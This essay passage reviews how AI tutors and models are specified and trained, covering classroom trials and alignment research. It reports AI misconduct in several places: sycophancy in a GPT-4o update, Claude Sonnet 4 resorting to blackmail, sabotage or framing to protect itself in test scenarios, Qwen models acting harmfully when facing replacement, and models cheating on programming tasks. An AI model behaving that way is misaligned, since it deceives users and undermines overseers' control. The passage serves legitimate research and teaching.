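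A developer could specify tutoring as a list of steps: ask to see the student's work, point out the mistake, give a hint. Anyone can check whether the tutor took these steps, but the list leaves out when each one is useful. A tutor following it may keep giving hints to a student who never learned what a slope is and needs an explanation.

The developer could instead supply recordings of good tutors. These preserve wording and timing that experts couldn't state as rules, but they leave out the experts' reasons. If the recorded tutors always hold back the answer, their behaviour fits both "make the student think" and "never discuss the answer." An imitator that learned the second rule would refuse to help a student who had found the line herself and wanted to check it.

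Experts who score how closely the tutor resembles a good one can reward qualities they recognise but can't define. But their scores miss whatever a transcript doesn't show, such as whether the student could solve a similar problem next week, so the tutor may get better at sounding like a teacher without teaching any better.

Rewarding the result preserves whatever works, even if nobody knows why it works, as in the wheel experiment. But this approach doesn't reveal which part of the tutoring worked, and it depends on measuring the right result. If the tutor is rewarded when students answer practice questions correctly, its best strategy is to give them the answers.

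Finally, the developer could tell the tutor its purpose, which is to help the student solve the next problem alone, and so to leave her every step she can manage. This covers situations that nobody foresaw, including the student who only wants to check her answer. But it is harder to check than a list of moves, and it fails if the tutor misjudges what she can manage or if the stated purpose is wrong. Anthropic moved toward this approach in January 2026 with a new "constitution" for its Claude models. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as teaching the chatbot how to think, not just what to do.

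### Two chatbots told to tutor

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, tested two specifications of a GPT-4 chatbot, GPT Base and GPT Tutor, on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem used the same concept as one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with GPT Base, with GPT Tutor, or with only their books and notes.

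GPT Base's prompt began with the goal of tutoring a student through the process of solving the problem, but it also included the line "Please follow the student's instructions carefully." The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and GPT Base typically gave them an answer.

The prompt for GPT Tutor was much more specific. It told the model to ask for the student's work before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution. Teachers also supplied the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes students were likely to make, and guidance on responding to them. If a student had made no progress on the parallel line, for example, GPT Tutor was to ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

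The table shows the average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as previous grades.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. The confidence interval for its effect on the exam runs from about 0.11 standard deviations worse to 0.08 better, so it is unlikely to have helped much. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots helped students learn.

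GPT Base also made many mistakes, giving the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it each practice problem ten times. But students did not do detectably worse on the exam problems that matched the ones it reasoned badly about. We would expect them to do worse if they had studied its solutions and learned wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had mostly copied the answers without thinking about them. Students using GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly tried the problem themselves or asked for help with a step.

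The student's own effort is therefore probably what makes the practice work, and GPT Tutor's prompt explicitly protected it. But GPT Tutor had correct solutions, notes on common mistakes and an instruction to withhold answers, so the trial can't show which of these prevented the harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that because the researchers randomised the chatbots, not how students thought, the results suggest but do not establish that a better design prevents the harm. The exam also took place in the same session as the practice, so we don't know how long either effect lasted.

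### A tutor built on teaching research

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a GPT-4 tutor with a good class rather than with unaided practice. The class used *active learning*, in which students work through problems in small groups with help from staff. In the first week, half of the 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard studied surface tension at home with the tutor, while the others studied it in class. The groups swapped the next week for a lesson on fluid flow. Both versions of each lesson used the same worksheet and the same introductions, which students at home watched on video.

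The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons. Afterwards, it was 4.5 for students who used the tutor and 3.5 for those who were in class, so the gain with the tutor was more than twice as large. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 60 minutes of learning in class. After adjusting for background knowledge and other differences, the researchers estimated the tutor's advantage at 0.63 standard deviations, and thought this was an underestimate because many students scored near the top of the test.

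The researchers worked out how to build in each of seven teaching practices. Three went into the prompt: keeping students active, limiting how much they had to take in at once, and encouraging them to believe they could improve. The prompt told the model to give only one step at a time, though the model could reveal the answer if a student demanded it. A prompt could not reliably guide students through problems with several parts, so the software presented the parts in order. For accuracy, the researchers wrote out a full solution to every problem.

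The other two practices were giving timely feedback on each student's own difficulty and letting students set their own pace. Kestin and colleagues think these explain most of the advantage, because one teacher can't provide them for a whole class. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. Students also used the tutor at home but worked in groups in class, and they took the test right after the lesson.

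The two trials don't contradict each other. The Harvard students used the tutor to learn new material, whereas the Turkish students were practising something a teacher had just reviewed, which may have left GPT Tutor less to add. The comparison groups were different too.

A third trial is harder to reconcile with the idea that hints protect learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, reports that researchers in Munich gave 452 programming students a 90-minute exercise with ChatGPT, with a tutor called Iris designed to guide them in steps, or with neither. Both AI groups did better on the exercise. On a supervised test without AI, the Iris group scored 0.07 standard deviations below the group that had no AI, and the ChatGPT group scored 0.01 below. The trial showed neither visible harm from free access to answers nor a visible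 benefit from guidance.

The timing of help may matter as well as its content. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students learned by writing hints for other people's incorrect programs. Students who had AI help from the start averaged 4.75 on a later test, while those who got it after a delay averaged 5.67 and the baseline group averaged 5.70. This fits the idea that students need to think first, but the evidence is weak because the groups were small and the researchers had to select 20 students from the first group to make its starting scores comparable.

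### When a good score stops being good news

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people aim at it. Suppose experts rate tutors partly on how many guiding questions the tutors ask before helping. The numbers below are invented.

| Questions before any help | Experts' rating | Exam marks gained |
|---|---|---|
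| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 |

If human tutors never ask more than two questions, the experts' rating looks like an excellent measure, because students always learn more from tutors with higher ratings. A developer who chooses among those three styles by rating will also choose the one that teaches best. But a developer who can generate all five styles will choose the one with four questions, which has the highest rating but adds only one mark to the exam score, perhaps because students start guessing or give up.

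The rating was accurate over the range where researchers had checked it. It failed because the developer could go beyond that range, which is easier with a model than with a human tutor. This could happen in therapy too. When Baldo and colleagues had models continue human therapy sessions, the models relied on questions much more than the clinicians had. Observers' ratings of competence only weakly predict how much patients improve, even with human therapists, and may predict it less well with a chatbot trained to score highly on those ratings.

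### Rewarding approval

Measuring results instead of form helps only if they are the right results. For a chatbot, the easiest result to measure is whether the user liked the reply.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked useful, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

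The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and users who tried it in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and gave more weight to the positive results.

A student might well give a thumbs-up to a reply that solves her homework. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and students who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better when they hadn't. A developer who trained a tutor on these opinions would have had no sign that GPT Base was doing harm.

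Developers can also reward replies that meet criteria written for each case. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues did this at OpenAI for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, caution about serious risks and willingness to accept correction. For example, if a user asked whether a medical study the model had cited was real, the model earned a reward for retracting a claim it couldn't verify. These conversations made up only 5% of the model's reward-based training, and the researchers compared the result with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training.

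The model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. In another experiment, the extra training used only conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 tests of other things, including whether it cheated on programming tasks. This suggests that rewarding good conduct can teach a model something broader than the cases the reward covers. However, the tests measured the model's behavior, not whether users were better off.

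### Learning the reasons as well as the behaviour

AI companies face the tutor's problem when they train models to behave safely, because they can't show a model every situation it will meet. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching reasoning models the text of the company's safety rules and training them to think about those rules before answering. *On Deliberative Alignment* quotes the method, in which researchers put the relevant rules in the prompt, collected answers in which the model reasoned about them, removed the rules from the prompt, and trained the model on the remaining prompts and answers.

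*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows why examples alone may not be enough. The researchers wanted to teach a small model certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because the preferred cheeses are affordable or because they are American. The researchers trained one copy of the model on documents that gave affordability as the reason and another on documents that gave American origin, then trained both on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

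In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether reasons also help with more serious behaviour. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could protect itself or its goals through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations only reduced this to 15%.

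The researchers then generated new examples by temporarily instructing the AI to act openly and within the rules, and removed those instructions before training. The AI also behaved well in these examples, but it was more likely to explain the values behind its choice. Training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. This comparison is close to a removal test for reasons, but the temporary instructions may have improved the examples in other ways.

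Examples from a quite different setting, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked even more efficiently. Anthropic's team needed only 3 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of this advice to reduce misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. When they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the rate rose to 19%. Leaving out a step that improved the users' questions raised it only to 2%, which could have been chance.

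Li and colleagues ran similar tests on two models from Alibaba. They trained the models first on documents that explained a set of principles, then on example conversations that followed those principles. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions when they were about to be replaced.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
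| Documents about the principles, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to matching the two combined. But on Qwen3-32B, the examples alone caught up when there were many more of them, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

The team also compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one of the same length that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions improved the models' behaviour, but reasons did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify something harmful. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with more rules and 2% with reasons.

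OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, gives a reason for caution. The researchers trained a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents describing AIs that behave well and their reasons for rejecting the alternative. They trained another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, then gave both copies further training in reasoning. The first copy did better on questions that closely resembled the documents, but there was no consistent difference on more realistic tests, and the second copy behaved better on some of them.

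These findings may be compatible. OpenAI deliberately left out the usual safety training, so its models never saw examples of the behaviour they had read about. In Li and colleagues' experiment, documents alone did much worse than documents and examples together. Blackmail was also one of the few realistic tests on which OpenAI's stories about good behaviour helped, and the Anthropic studies relied heavily on similar tests, so the Anthropic results may make the method look more general than it is. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

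Reasons can also improve a specification's appeal more than its effect. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), people overwhelmingly preferred a set of principles drawn from human reasons and values to one produced by an earlier method. Models trained on the two sets differed in emphasis but scored about the same on standard tests.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a more flexible approach than teaching a model one set of principles. The researchers gave the model a different set, drawn at random, with each training question, so that it would learn to reason from whatever principles a user supplied. They then tested it on principles it had never seen. A school could give such a model its own account of what tutoring is for, but the account would have to be right, unlike most of the theories in the wheel experiment.

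### Taking an AI tutor apart

A factorial trial could show which parts of a tutor's specification matter. GPT Tutor combined at least three: it withheld the full solution, asked for the student's own attempt first, and had teachers' notes on the problem. The trial would switch each of these on or off independently, giving eight versions. Luettgau and colleagues used the same design for their advice trial.

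The active control would be the version with all three switched off, in which participants still use a friendly chatbot and spend the same time on the same problems. A separate group that practised from a book would show whether having a chatbot helps at all.

The main outcome should be a test on new problems that students take without AI, some time after the lesson. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes a trial with such a test two weeks later. The trial would compare students with no tutor, students with a tutor that withholds answers, and students with the same tutor set to explain them, to find out whether withholding is what helps.

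Each main effect in the factorial trial compares the half of the students who had a component with the half who didn't. As in the earlier calculation for dismantling studies, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 392 students in each half, or 784 in all. Researchers can test all three components with the same 784 students, whereas three separate trials would need 2,352. If they had to assign whole classes of 20, and classes differed as much as the therapists in the earlier clustering example, they would need about 1,530 students.

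With software, researchers can assign each student to a version separately, since each student has their own login. Students may still share answers with the person at the next desk.

Software has other advantages over human therapists and tutors. Researchers can remove one sentence from a prompt without changing the rest, while a therapist who has to avoid a favourite technique may lose confidence or use another one more. Software also avoids the problem of therapists knowing that they are delivering the inferior treatment. It keeps a full record of what it said and can look the same to everyone. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, students saw the same screen whether a human tutor wrote the messages or checked ones drafted by an AI.

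Researchers can assign the same person to a new version of an exercise after every session. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) did this with 25 psychotherapy students who practised on simulated patients for five weeks. After each session, the software randomly gave students AI feedback or none, and asked them to reflect on either particular replies or the whole session. Students who got feedback and reflected on particular replies rated the exercise 5.90 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.61 for those who got no feedback and reflected on the whole session. Neither feedback nor reflecting on particular replies had a detectable effect on the ratings by itself.

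But in the session after this favourite exercise, students made less use of one of the measured skills, asking strong questions. Louie and colleagues suggest that they may have been trying other approaches. Students may also have liked the exercise more than it helped them, and the trial can't show which explanation is right. Repeated assignment works best for effects that appear quickly and then fade. The effect of a successful lesson will last after the student moves to the next version, so a trial of lasting learning should usually assign each student only once.

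Deleting an instruction from a model's prompt also may not remove the ingredient. A model that isn't told to give hints may give them anyway, just as ordinary ChatGPT may act like a therapist when someone brings it a problem. The deletion may have side effects too, such as making replies longer or less friendly. Researchers therefore need to check the transcripts to see whether the versions differed in the intended way and no other. If instructions aren't reliable enough, researchers can build the ingredient into the software. In *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, a separate part of the system checks each of the tutor's replies and decides whether to withhold the answer.

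Students can also distort the results by abandoning the tutor they were assigned. Someone tired of hints can ask another chatbot for the answer, and the students who stay with the strict tutor may be the most motivated. Researchers should include everyone they assigned in their analysis, even those who gave up, and try to test them all. This is hard even in a small study. In the hint-writing experiment, 97 students took the first test and only 62 took the last one.
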